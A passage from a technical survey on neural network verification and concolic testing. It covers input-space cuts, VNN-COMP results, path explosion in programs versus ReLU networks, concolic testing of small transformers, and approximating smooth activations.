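Splitting the inputs instead of the neurons can also tighten the bounds. ReluVal, for example, repeatedly halves the range of one input. This works badly when a neuron's phase depends on two inputs together, as Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show with a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

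```
ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 - x1)
```

The first neuron is stable, but the second changes phase along the diagonal x1 = x2. Replacing the second neuron with its upper line gives a bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. No matter how many times we halve the ranges, the box at the corner (1, 1) still contains part of the diagonal. If that box has sides of length d, its bound is 1 + d/2, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A single cut along the diagonal gives the exact maximum, because the output is x2 on one side and x1 on the other.

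Their tool, DCut, makes such cuts by rotating the coordinates until the diagonal becomes the edge of a box. A small linear program that involves only the inputs finds the size of the new box. In this example, the rotated box extends beyond the original square, so the bound is still 1.5. But DCut has now determined the phases of both neurons, and recomputing the bound in the original coordinates gives 1.

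A neuron in a deeper layer usually changes phase along a bent border, which a single straight cut cannot follow. DCut therefore uses linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron's pre-activation. This can create three cases: the lower bound is positive and the neuron is certainly on, the upper bound is negative and it is certainly off, or the phase is still undetermined. Because of the third case, the search may never finish.

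Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of the tests, sometimes far fewer. On one test of property 3, it proved the result with 64 verified subproblems, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the tests, because it has to solve linear programs to place the cuts. Hjort and Rezine did not compare DCut with α,β-CROWN, which avoids these linear programs and can already split on neurons.

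### Results of the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. Related problems are grouped into benchmarks, and the organisers rescale the points so that each benchmark counts equally.

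α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. The table shows how many problems five of the tools solved in the main track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

| Tool | Main method | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation with branch and bound | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | several methods, with branch and bound on a GPU | – | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | 2,092 | 2,679 |
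| NeuralSAT | clause learning | 2,437 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | star sets with approximations | 1,596 | 1,378 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track. Ladner and colleagues conclude that bound propagation on GPUs, combined with branch and bound, works best, as it did the year before. Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also develop nnenum, created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

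NeuralSAT's fall from second place to fourth is weak evidence about clause learning. Both reports list the same version of the tool, and 86 of its 94 wrong answers in 2026 came from a single benchmark, where the penalties cancelled out 963 correct answers.

The next table shows how many problems each tool solved in 2026, by network size. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits.

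| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 92 |
| Malware detection | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 149 | 149 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 137 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 136 | 35 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 15 | – |

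Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had taken more than four days for property 1 alone.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable. SuperSimple solved nearly all the malware problems without splitting. On the two sets of photographs, it found counterexamples but no proofs, partly because the benchmark organisers had removed images that CROWN alone could verify. α,β-CROWN produced 127 and 139 proofs on these sets. Across the main track, SuperSimple produced 544 proofs and α,β-CROWN 1,982, although SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU.

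One benchmark translates random logical formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, much as Stargalla and colleagues do to prove that counting regions is hard. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 100 problems, but nnenum solved only 31. Ordinary solvers handle random formulas of this size easily, so these results do not mean that the hard cases have disappeared.

The results also depend on how the organisers check the answers. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample therefore overturns another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly in a fixed test environment.

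A false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators removed most images with known counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

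Even the best tool runs out of time on some problems. Kaulen's tests on six classifiers timed out in 2,994 of 60,000 attempts, about 5%. He selected 60 problems of varying difficulty for the 2026 competition, including 18 of these timeouts. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

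## How activation-pattern explosion differs from path explosion in programs

Path explosion has the same cause in programs and in ReLU networks. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) concludes that current techniques make it feasible to analyse larger programs but do not entirely solve the problem. But the number of paths also depends on what the tests examine and how they are connected, and programs and networks differ so much in these ways that some remedies work for only one of them.

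### Thirty if-statements and thirty ReLUs

*Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) uses a small program that compares four input letters with "b", "a", "d" and "!", and crashes if at least three match. Each if-statement reads a different letter, so all 16 combinations of outcomes are feasible. A version with 30 letters has 2^30 paths, about a billion.

A layer of 30 ReLUs can have as many, but only if it has at least 30 inputs. The hyperplane formula gives the following maximums. The last column assumes that checking one path takes a millisecond.

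| Inputs | Maximum number of regions | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.03 s |
| 2 | 466 | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 174,437 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 53 million | 15 hours |
| 30 or more | 1.07 billion | 12 days |

The same limits would apply to a program whose 30 tests all compared weighted sums of its inputs with constants. But a program can also use nonlinear tests. For example, it can read a single 32-bit integer and test 30 of its bits, which gives 2^30 paths from one input. A single layer of ReLUs can't do this, although the tent maps come close by using depth, since the phases of their ten branching neurons determine the first ten binary digits of x.

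*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) proves that having few inputs keeps verification manageable for networks with one hidden layer. Its algorithm solves linear programs in every region. With N ReLUs and n inputs, the bound on its running time grows like N^(n+2), not counting the time needed to solve each linear program. Doubling the number of ReLUs therefore multiplies the bound by 16 for 2 inputs and by about 4 billion for 30 inputs.

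A similar result holds for networks that compute the maximum of several minimums of affine functions. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but rewriting a deep one may require exponentially more neurons, so the result doesn't make deep networks easy to verify.

### Loops and function calls

Baldoni and colleagues name loops and function calls as the main sources of path explosion in programs. One of their examples is a loop that reads a new input value on each pass and stops when the value is not positive, so the number of paths is unlimited. Tools often limit the number of passes, but can then miss important paths.

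A loop summary avoids this by describing many passes with one formula. Early methods could compute a summary only if each pass changed the variables by a fixed amount, and Baldoni and colleagues list nested loops as an open problem.

Godefroid, Levin and Molnar use a simpler shortcut in SAGE, Microsoft's concolic testing tool for Windows programs that read files. When a loop counts a byte down to zero, each pass adds a condition, but the last two conditions together fix the byte's starting value and imply all the others. SAGE discards the implied conditions, which cut the number of conditions tenfold in one search on a media player's code.

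Values in a feed-forward network only move forward from layer to layer, so it has no input-dependent loops. With N ReLUs, it has at most 2^N paths. That may still be far too many, and loop summaries can't reduce that number. A recurrent network is more like a program with a loop, since it applies the same layers to each item in a sequence.

Function summaries are easier to transfer. If a program calls a function three times and the function has ten paths, there can be 1,000 combinations. An analysis can instead examine the function once, record how its outputs depend on its inputs in the ten cases, and reuse the record for each call. A ReLU network calls the same function N times, and its summary has only two cases:

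```
(z > 0 and h = z)  or  (z <= 0 and h = 0)
```

Inserting this summary at every neuron produces the kind of merged formula that Böing and colleagues gave MathSAT, so the solver still has to handle the combinations of active and inactive neurons.

Summaries of whole layers are less useful because each layer usually has its own weights and runs only once per input. Convolutions are a partial exception, since they apply the same filter at many positions. Summaries have limits for programs too. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar expect that covering every path of an application that executes hundreds of millions of instructions would still be difficult in one night of testing.

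### How many branches one run meets

A program run reaches only the branches on its own path, and symbolic execution records a condition only when a branch depends on the input. These are some figures from SAGE's ten-hour searches, each started from a valid file.

| Program tested | Average instructions per run | Conditions on the first path | Tests generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed-file reader | 480,000 | 111 | 1,527 |
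| Animated-cursor reader | 2.1 million | 341 | 11,468 |
| Media parser | 271 million | 3,202 | 1,045 |
| Office 2007 application | 924 million | 15,745 | 3,008 |

Paths through the same program can also differ greatly in length. A file reader that makes 30 checks and stops at the first failure has only 31 paths, whereas 30 independent if-statements have 2^30. The starting file therefore matters. On another media parser, SAGE found crashes when it started from any of five valid files, but from only one of five meaningless ones. A search that started from 100 random bytes ended after about five minutes and 35 tests, probably because the parser rejects such files early.

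By contrast, a network evaluates every ReLU on every input, even random noise. A neuron that is off outputs zero, but the calculation continues, so a network has no equivalent of a file reader's early exit. Large models that route each input to only some of their parts are an exception.

But the fixed length also lets a GPU process many cases at once, as in β-CROWN. Program paths execute different instructions, which makes this kind of batching difficult. SAGE instead spreads its work over many processors. Its developers wrote in *ACM Queue* in 2012 that it had been running around the clock on an average of more than 100 machines or cores.

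Program paths vary in length, which was a problem for Wen and colleagues when they trained neural networks to predict whether a path condition has a solution. They wrote each path condition as a matrix with one row per constraint, and trained a separate network for each number of rows. For a given ReLU network, the matrix would always have N rows.

SAGE also changes the order of the concolic search because symbolic execution of a large program is slow. In one media search, a symbolic run took 25.5 minutes on average, while testing a file took seconds. SAGE negates every condition from a recorded run, one at a time, instead of only the last. In the four-letter example, one run on "good" leads to "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". A single symbolic run of the Office application produced all 3,008 tests in the table, while a depth-first search on a media file produced 18 tests in ten and a half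 hours.

The same search order would work on a ReLU network but would save less time, because computing a path condition takes only a few matrix multiplications. Getting as many tests as possible from each path condition therefore matters less.

### What a single branch means

A Windows bug shows why negating a single condition in a program is often worthwhile. The code for animated cursors reads records labelled "anih", and an earlier security patch checked the length of only the first one. A file therefore needed at least two to cause a crash, but each file Microsoft had used for random testing had only one. SAGE also started with a file that had only one, but it changed a "LIST" record into a second "anih" record and found the crash after 7,706 tests, in under eight hours.

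The programmer wrote the test for "anih" to separate different kinds of record, so reversing it makes the program do something different. Search heuristics use this by favouring paths likely to reach new code. The symbolic executor KLEE (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) prefers paths close to instructions it has not yet executed. It alternates this strategy with random choices so that it doesn't spend most of its time on a loop that creates many new paths.

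Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE for about an hour on each of 89 standard Unix tools. It held up to 95,982 unfinished paths in memory at once, and this maximum averaged 51,385 across the tools. Yet 3,321 tests covered 79.9% of the tools' lines, and simulating failed system calls raised this to 84.5%. The developers' tests, written over fifteen years, covered 67.7%. KLEE needed so few tests because many paths run through the same lines, and it saved a test only if that test reached something new.

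For programs too, coverage is an imperfect guide. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar found no consistent link between how much code was covered and whether new crashes were found. The number of successive constraint negations was a better guide. In the main searches of one parser that started from valid files, SAGE found every distinct crash within four negations. They caution that these results come from only two applications.

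Neither measure works well for networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and a single neuron need not switch on exactly at the boundary between meaningful cases. Some branches don't separate anything, since ReluSplitter can add neurons that change phase without changing the function. The number of reversed phases is also a poor measure of distance from a normal input. Xu and colleagues found many adversarial examples in the same activation region as the original image, while the gradient attack in the DeepCheck experiments changed a large part of the pattern. Verifiers therefore choose neurons by how much splitting them is likely to improve the bound.

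A newer search heuristic depends even more on the meaning of branches. Eslamimehr (2026), in *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration*, gives GPT-5.1 the source code and a list of unexplored branches and asks which are most likely to reveal a bug. The paper reports better coverage than ordinary concolic testing, but only on ten synthetic programs and a simplified payment system. A language model can learn something from a condition in a fraud check, but a ReLU network's code contains only weighted sums without meaningful names.

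### Jumps and continuous borders

Program behaviour can change abruptly at a branch. In the first example of symbolic execution, x = 10 causes a crash but 9 and 11 do not, so testing those two values would not reveal the crash. A ReLU's two branches agree at z = 0, so taking the wrong branch changes the neuron's output by only |z|. If the rest of the network magnifies a change in that neuron by at most a factor of K, the error in the final output is at most K·|z|.

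Patterns 110 and 111 of the three-neuron network, for example, have the outputs x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1. These differ by 2·x2 − 1, which is zero at the border x2 = 1/2 and only 0.02 at x2 = 0.51. Neighbouring paths therefore have similar outputs near their border, though K can be large enough that this holds only very close to it. The label can still change abruptly, since it depends on which score is highest.

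Continuity also makes approximate merging more accurate. If z lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the triangle relaxation overestimates the ReLU's output by at most 0.005, and a narrower range reduces the error further. If a program instead returns 0 on one branch and 1 on the other, a convex set that covers both must allow any value between 0 and 1 at the border, however narrow the range of z. State merging in symbolic execution avoids this problem by keeping the two cases separate within one formula.

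Gradients are useful for a similar reason. A network's gradient shows which way to change an input, whereas a program test such as x = 10 gives no direction. In *Neuro-Symbolic Execution*, Shen, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) train a neural network to imitate code that is too hard for a constraint solver, then use gradients to search for inputs that satisfy both the network and the ordinary constraints. Their tool found working exploits for 13 of 14 programs with difficult constraints. Because the network only approximates the code, each candidate input still needs testing on the real program.

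Continuity doesn't reduce the number of paths in an exact enumeration, which counts two regions separately even if the network computes almost the same function on both. It only helps methods that tolerate small errors or use gradients.

### Difficult conditions and dense conditions

*On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (2017) distinguishes path explosion from failures of symbolic reasoning, in which a tool interprets the code incorrectly and generates wrong tests. Programs cause both problems. If a pointer could refer to several objects, KLEE copies the current path for each one, so paths can multiply even without an if-statement. KLEE also needs about 2,500 lines of handwritten code to imitate roughly 40 operating-system calls.

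SAGE replaces the results of multiplication, division and bit operations with concrete values and does not model pointers that depend on the input. Partly for these reasons, more than 60% of its new inputs often followed a different path from the one it had predicted. Strings add further difficulties. Shen and colleagues describe a simplified web server in which the lengths of two text fields control several loops, and these loops determine where the program writes in memory. They report that KLEE has to try characters one after another to find the overflow.

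A ReLU network has no pointers, strings or system calls, and its path conditions are linear. An input that the solver finds for a path therefore always follows that path, unless rounding errors interfere.

But the conditions in a program usually involve only a few inputs each, and solvers can take advantage of that. Suppose that a path requires i < j, j < 20 and k > 0. To find out whether i can equal 20, KLEE ignores the condition on k because it has no connection with the other two. KLEE also stores earlier answers for reuse. Cadar and colleagues measured the effect on runs that took five minutes without either optimisation:

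| Optimisations | Solver queries | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,717 | 300 s |
| Ignoring unrelated conditions | 13,717 | 166 s |
| Reusing answers | 8,174 | 177 s |
| Both | 699 | 20 s |

The two optimisations work much better together because KLEE is more likely to have seen a shorter query before.

In a fully connected network, almost every condition involves every input, so there are rarely unrelated conditions to ignore. A path condition in DeepCheck's MNIST network has 30 inequalities over 784 pixels, or up to 23,520 coefficients. Convolutional networks are sparser in their early layers, where each neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, but the patches grow with depth.

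Slicing, which removes code that cannot affect the result in question, also depends on parts of the program being independent. Baldoni and colleagues describe a related method that divides the inputs into groups that do not interact, then explores one group at a time. If the 30 letters in the earlier program each controlled a separate output, 31 runs would be enough to test both outcomes of every if-statement and see all their effects. In a network, most inputs enter the same sums, so they usually cannot be divided this way. A neuron that is off can create a small division, as when h3 cuts off h1 in the three-neuron network.

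Reusing answers works unchanged for networks. NeuralSAT and the method of Rangaya and colleagues already do this with contradictory combinations of phases. KLEE also checks whether a solution to a shorter list of conditions satisfies the longer one, much as nnenum uses a known point to avoid a call to the linear-programming solver.

Restricting the inputs in advance also helps with both kinds of explosion. A program tester can fix the length of a file or its first few bytes, so that the search skips every branch that contradicts them. Baldoni and colleagues warn that too narrow a restriction can exclude important paths. When a verifier checks small changes to one image, however, the property concerns only those changes, so restricting the inputs to them excludes nothing relevant. It also makes many neurons stable.

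## Concolic testing of a transformer image classifier

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Chih-Duo Hong and colleagues, 2025; revised June 2026) applies concolic testing to small transformers, although transformers have no exact translation into if-statements with affine branches. The tester finds many inputs that change the label a classifier assigns. But the branches it explores in the attention layers come mainly from one programming precaution, and the same function could be written without them.

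### How PyCT records branches

The tester extends PyCT, a concolic testing tool for Python programs. PyCT replaces each chosen input with an object that holds both a concrete value and a symbolic expression. If x is 2, for example, x + 1 becomes the pair (3, x + 1). As Chen, Hong and Yu (2026) explain in *Concolixir*, Python calls a special method of this object to get a true or false value for an if-statement, and PyCT uses the call to record the condition. The rest is the usual concolic loop, with CVC5 as the solver.

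This works only while the program stays in ordinary Python. A library function may return a plain number, losing the symbolic expression. Chen and colleagues call this symbolic downgrading. In ordinary programs, they work around it by having a language model suggest concrete inputs when the solver fails or the search stalls. Neural network code, however, does nearly all its arithmetic in libraries.

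Yu, Chi and Chen (2024), in *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*, therefore rewrote the layers of Keras networks as Python loops, including convolutions, max-pooling and two kinds of recurrent layer. Sigmoid and tanh gave them a different problem. These functions are smooth, so their usual code has no branches to explore, and Yu and colleagues added some. Their sigmoid amounts to this:

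```
if x == 0:     return 1/(1 + exp(-x))
elif x >= T:   return 1/(1 + exp(-x))
elif x <= -T:  return 1/(1 + exp(-x))
else:          return 1/(1 + exp(-x))
```

All four branches return the same formula, so the tests have no effect on the network's output. They only give the solver targets, so that PyCT will try inputs that put the neuron exactly at zero, or beyond the threshold T, where the output is close to 0 or 1.

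### Searching for unfair decisions

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) uses PyCT to look for decisions that depend on a protected attribute such as race, age or sex. PyCT takes one person's data, makes the protected attribute symbolic and searches for a value that changes the label. With up to 1,500 people per network as starting points, it found such cases in 23 of 25 fully connected networks. Fairify, a dedicated fairness verifier limited to 30 minutes per network, found such cases in 19 networks. The comparison favours PyCT somewhat, since it had no such limit and took ten hours to find a case in one network.

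Testing people one by one cannot show that a network is fair, so an extension called PyFair joins two copies of the network that share every input except the protected ones. It then searches for inputs on which the copies disagree. If it explores every path without finding any, the network is fair, at least in exact arithmetic.

To test this, Huang and colleagues took five networks and set all the weights on a protected attribute to zero, so that it could not affect the output. PyFair proved only two of the five fair within 30 minutes, finishing one of them two seconds before the limit. Fairness is obvious from the weights in these networks, but a path search still has to work through the phases of both copies. Huang and colleagues name path explosion as the main obstacle to wider verification.

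PyFair was more useful for finding faults. In three networks that had been retrained with other methods to reduce bias, random sampling found biased decisions in only 1.0% to 2.6% of cases. PyFair still found at least one biased decision in each network.

### Attention in plain Python

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. In the simplest classifier that Hong and colleagues tested, each token holds the three colour values of one pixel, so a photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 tokens. An attention layer combines information from different tokens:

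1. Three affine maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors.
2. The score of token u for token t is the dot product of t's query and u's key, divided by a constant. The scores for one token t form a row.
3. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of every score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in the row.
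4. The output for t is the average of all the values, using the weights in row t. Another affine map follows.

None of these steps needs an if-statement. The branches come from a precaution against overflow. In double precision, exp(710) is already too large to represent, so careful implementations first subtract the largest score in a row from every score in it. In plain Python, a loop finds this maximum:

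```
current = scores[t][0]
for u in range(1, L):
    if scores[t][u] > current:
        current = scores[t][u]
```

A row of L scores has L − 1 of these tests, but not all of them involve the symbolic input. If one colour value of one pixel is symbolic, it affects every score in that pixel's row but only one score in each other row. With 1,024 tokens, this gives at least 2,046 symbolic tests. An attention layer can have several heads, and each additional head repeats the calculation with different weights, adding as many tests again.

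### Two tokens worked in full

Hong and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy transformer that has two tokens of one number each. The first token is the symbolic input v, which starts at 2, and the second is always 1. Apart from a common factor of 1/√2, these are the scores:

| | Score of token 1 | Score of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 | 6v + 6 |
| Row 2 | 6v + 6 | 12 |

At v = 2, row 1 contains 27 and 18, and row 2 contains 18 and 12. The first score is larger in both rows, so neither if-statement updates the maximum. The if-statement in row 2 would update it if 12 > 6v + 6. PyCT adds the existing outcome for row 1 to this condition and passes both to the solver, which may return v = −3. The toy model classifies this input as class 8 instead of class 9, so the attack succeeds.

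The condition 12 > 6v + 6 alone only requires v < 1. But v = 0 would not be a solution, because it would also change the outcome in row 1. The two tests give three feasible paths:

| Input | Largest score in row 1 | Largest score in row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| v ≥ 1 | token 1 | token 1 |
| −1 < v < 1 | token 2 | token 2 |
| v ≤ −1 | token 1 | token 2 |

(At v = 1 and v = −1 there are ties, which the code settles in favour of the earlier token.)

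The path conditions are no longer linear. Token 1's score for itself contains v², because both its query and its key depend on v. Token 1 therefore has the largest score in row 1 on two separate intervals of v, whereas linear inequalities always describe a single convex set. CVC5 can handle such a condition, but a linear-programming solver can't. The toy example has one symbolic number and needs only quadratic inequalities, but polynomial conditions become much harder to solve as the number of variables grows.

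### Branches that belong to the code

Subtracting the same number m from every score in a row multiplies each exponential by exp(−m). This factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights do not depend on m. Code that subtracted the first score instead of the largest, or subtracted nothing, would compute the same function without any of these branches, as long as no exponential overflowed.

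The toy transformer accordingly has no discontinuity where its path changes. Token 1's weight in row 2 is 0.511 at v = 1.01, 0.500 at v = 1 and 0.489 at v = 0.99.

One can also write max(0, z) without an if-statement, but the function still has a kink at z = 0 and is affine on either side. The number of paths through a ReLU network therefore reflects the function it computes, except where neurons cancel out or have no effect. In this softmax code, the number of paths depends instead on how the programmer guarded against overflow, and the paths don't divide the inputs into regions where the function is simple, since softmax is as curved within a path as it is across the border between paths.

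The comparisons determine which token has the largest weight in each row, so they are reasonable targets for a search, like the extra tests in the sigmoid code. But the label can change while the largest-weight token in every row stays the same, and vice versa.

### Freezing the exponentials

Constraint solvers cannot decide every condition that contains exponentials, so the Python code passes only the concrete number to the exponential function and drops the symbolic expression. For the rest of the run, PyCT treats the attention weights as constants that do not depend on v. DART likewise treated products of input-dependent values as constants.

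The toy transformer shows how large the error can be. At v = 2, the weights in row 2 are about 0.986 and 0.014. The first entries of the two value vectors are v + 1 and 2, so with the weights held constant, PyCT's expression for the first entry of token 2's output is 0.986·(v + 1) + 0.028. At v = −3, this expression gives −1.94, but the true output is 2.00 because nearly all the weight has moved to token 2.

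Freezing the weights keeps the conditions manageable. The output of the attention layer is affine in v, so if the layers in between are piecewise affine, the scores in a second attention layer are also at most quadratic. But any condition recorded after the first softmax may be wrong for a new value of v. An input from the solver may then follow a different path from the predicted one, and a path may be feasible even if the solver reports that it has no solution.

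PyCT uses the solver only to find an input that takes another branch, then checks whether the label has changed. DeepCheck instead used the solver to find an input that gets a different label.

Hong and colleagues run every candidate on the original model and count it only if the label changes there. This check rules out false alarms, including any caused by errors in the Python translation. They did not separately measure how closely the translation agrees with the original. The check cannot recover attacks that the search missed. To prove that no attack exists, a verifier would have to bound the exponentials instead of holding them fixed.

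### Which branch to try first

One run can add hundreds of branches to the queue, so the tester needs a rule for choosing the next path. Sun and colleagues call this rule the key factor in the performance of concolic testing. Their tool, DeepConcolic, chooses by coverage. Hong and colleagues instead rank branches by their estimated influence on the output, using SHAP, a method from game theory. SHAP measures how much an input contributes to the model's output by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the other inputs.

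The tester uses SHAP first to choose which colour value to make symbolic, then to rate the neurons associated with each branch. For hidden layers in networks with skip connections, it uses an estimate that takes less computation: the gradient multiplied by the difference between a neuron's value and its average. This estimate is similar to DeepCheck's coi score, which multiplied a pixel's coefficient by the pixel's value.

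Influential branches can lie deep in the network, behind long path conditions that take a long time to solve. The ranking therefore also penalises length:

```
priority = (1 - α)*log10(influence) - α*log10(length + 1)
```

With α = 0.6, a branch with influence 0.01 and path length 99 has priority −2.0, so it comes before a branch with influence 0.1 and path length 999, which has priority −2.2.

The table compares several orders on a transformer with two attention layers, using 100 images and a limit of 30 minutes per image.

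| Order of branches | Labels changed | Median time | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 56 | 467.7 s | 746 |
| Influence only (α = 0) | 40 | 1,800.1 s | 1,029 |
| Influence and length (α = 0.6) | 60 | 230.1 s | 285 |
| Length only (α = 1) | 60 | 238.5 s | 258 |

Ranking path conditions by both length and SHAP influence halved the median time compared with the oldest-first order, and Hong and colleagues conclude that SHAP guidance mainly makes the search more efficient. But ranking by length alone did almost exactly as well, and ranking by influence alone did worse than not ranking at all. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying short path conditions first, which requires no estimate of influence.

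### Results on five classifiers

The main experiment used three transformers and two convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues tested each network on the first 100 test images, with a limit of 900 seconds per image. PyCT could change one colour value of one pixel. They compared PyCT with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate changes and improves them by trial and error, using only the model's outputs.

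| Classifier | Parameters | Labels changed by differential evolution | Labels changed by PyCT | Mean time for PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 | 470 s |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 | 272 s |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 | 327 s |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 21 | 85 | 500 s |
| VGG16 | 15.0 million | 33 | 75 | 439 s |

PyCT changed the label in 300 of the 500 cases, and differential evolution did so in 75. In 236 cases only PyCT succeeded, and in 11 only differential evolution did.

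PyCT had its highest success rates on the convolutional networks, although they are at least 28 times as large as any of the transformers. When only one number is symbolic, each ReLU condition is just a bound on that number, as in DeepCheck's one-pixel search, so a large network is less of a problem than it would be in a search over all pixels.

The gap between the two methods partly depends on the baseline's setup. Differential evolution found few new attacks near the end of the 900 seconds, and Hong and colleagues suspect that it had stagnated or reached its limit on model runs. They also tried random values for the pixel SHAP had selected, which changed the label in only 1% to 5% of tests, so the choice of pixel does not explain PyCT's success. A stronger control would be to run the model on all 256 levels a colour value can have in an ordinary image file. This is feasible when only one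 number varies, and it needs no solver.

The times exclude the SHAP calculations, which Hong and colleagues did not log. They acknowledge that some of the results reflect tuning: they picked α = 0.6 after comparing six values on the two-layer transformer, and chose a separate limit on the size of the symbolic search for each family of models. The models misclassified some of the 100 images from the start, so a changed label is not always a new error. All three transformers are tiny by current standards, and Hong and colleagues leave larger vision transformers and stronger attacks to future work.

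## Smooth activations, softmax and attention in verifiers

Verifiers enclose each curved function in a transformer between straight lines, and split the range of a neuron's value where the lines are too far apart. They can't list a transformer's affine pieces, because most of its functions have none. Approximating each curve with many short line segments would keep the if-statements but make path explosion much worse. Verifiers also can't hold attention weights constant, as PyCT does, because their proofs must cover every permitted input.

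### Why these functions have no affine pieces

Three common smooth activation functions are

```
sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z))
SiLU(z)    = z * sigmoid(z)
GELU(z)    = z * Φ(z)
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard normal distribution is below z. Near any point, a power series describes each of these functions exactly. If such a function were affine on even a very short interval, it would have to be affine everywhere, and none of the three is. The same argument applies to softmax. The language model GPT-2 uses GELU, as Ataei notes in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

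Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. A score is the product of a query and a key, so, as in the toy transformer, it stays quadratic even if we fix the phase of every neuron. The layer then multiplies the attention weights by the values, which also depend on the input. Transformers also typically use layer normalisation, which divides each token by a measure of its spread.

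### The cost of approximating GELU with branches

A chord is a straight line between two points on a curve. Over an interval of width w, it differs from the curve by at most w²/8 times the largest absolute second derivative. For GELU, that derivative peaks at about 0.80, at z = 0. By this bound, keeping the error within 0.01 requires w to be at most about 0.317, so covering the range from −4 to 4 takes 26 equal pieces. Outside this range, GELU differs from ReLU by less than 0.0002.

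Pieces of equal length are wasteful because GELU is nearly straight at both ends of the range. About ten pieces are enough if they are short near zero and longer further out. With only ReLU's two pieces, the error can reach 0.17.

A network with N neurons and k pieces per neuron has at most k^N combinations of pieces, according to *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018). A path condition needs up to 2N inequalities, instead of the N needed for ReLU, because a middle piece has both a lower and an upper bound.

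With few inputs, many of these combinations are infeasible. A neuron in the first layer with 26 pieces has 25 parallel borders, which never cross each other. For a single layer of 30 neurons and n inputs, the maximum number of regions is the sum of C(30,i)·25^i for i from 0 to n:

| Inputs | 30 ReLUs | 30 neurons with 26 pieces each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 751 |
| 2 | 466 | 272,626 |
| 5 | 174,437 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
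| 30 or more | 1.07 billion | 2.8 × 10^42 |

So the approximation is affordable when one or two inputs vary, as in DeepCheck's searches, but hopeless when a whole image does.

The approximate network also computes a slightly different function, so a proof about it applies to the original only if the proof allows for the difference. Suppose the approximation is within 0.01 of GELU, and the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to at most 5. GELU's steepest slope is about 1.13, so an error of e in one layer can grow to 1.13·5·e + 0.01 in the next. Starting from 0.01, the error bound grows to 0.07, 0.39 and 2.2 over the next three layers.

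A more careful analysis adds a separate error variable, between −0.01 and 0.01, to each neuron's output. Errors that reach a later neuron by several routes can then partly cancel, and each path remains a linear program. The paths still cover every input, but an input near the border between two pieces may now satisfy both path conditions, because the error variables make the exact pre-activation uncertain.

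Developers can avoid the problem by training with a piecewise linear activation function. The hard sigmoid, for example, replaces the sigmoid with three straight pieces, and *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* gives exact star-set rules for it.

### Splitting a neuron's range instead of its phase

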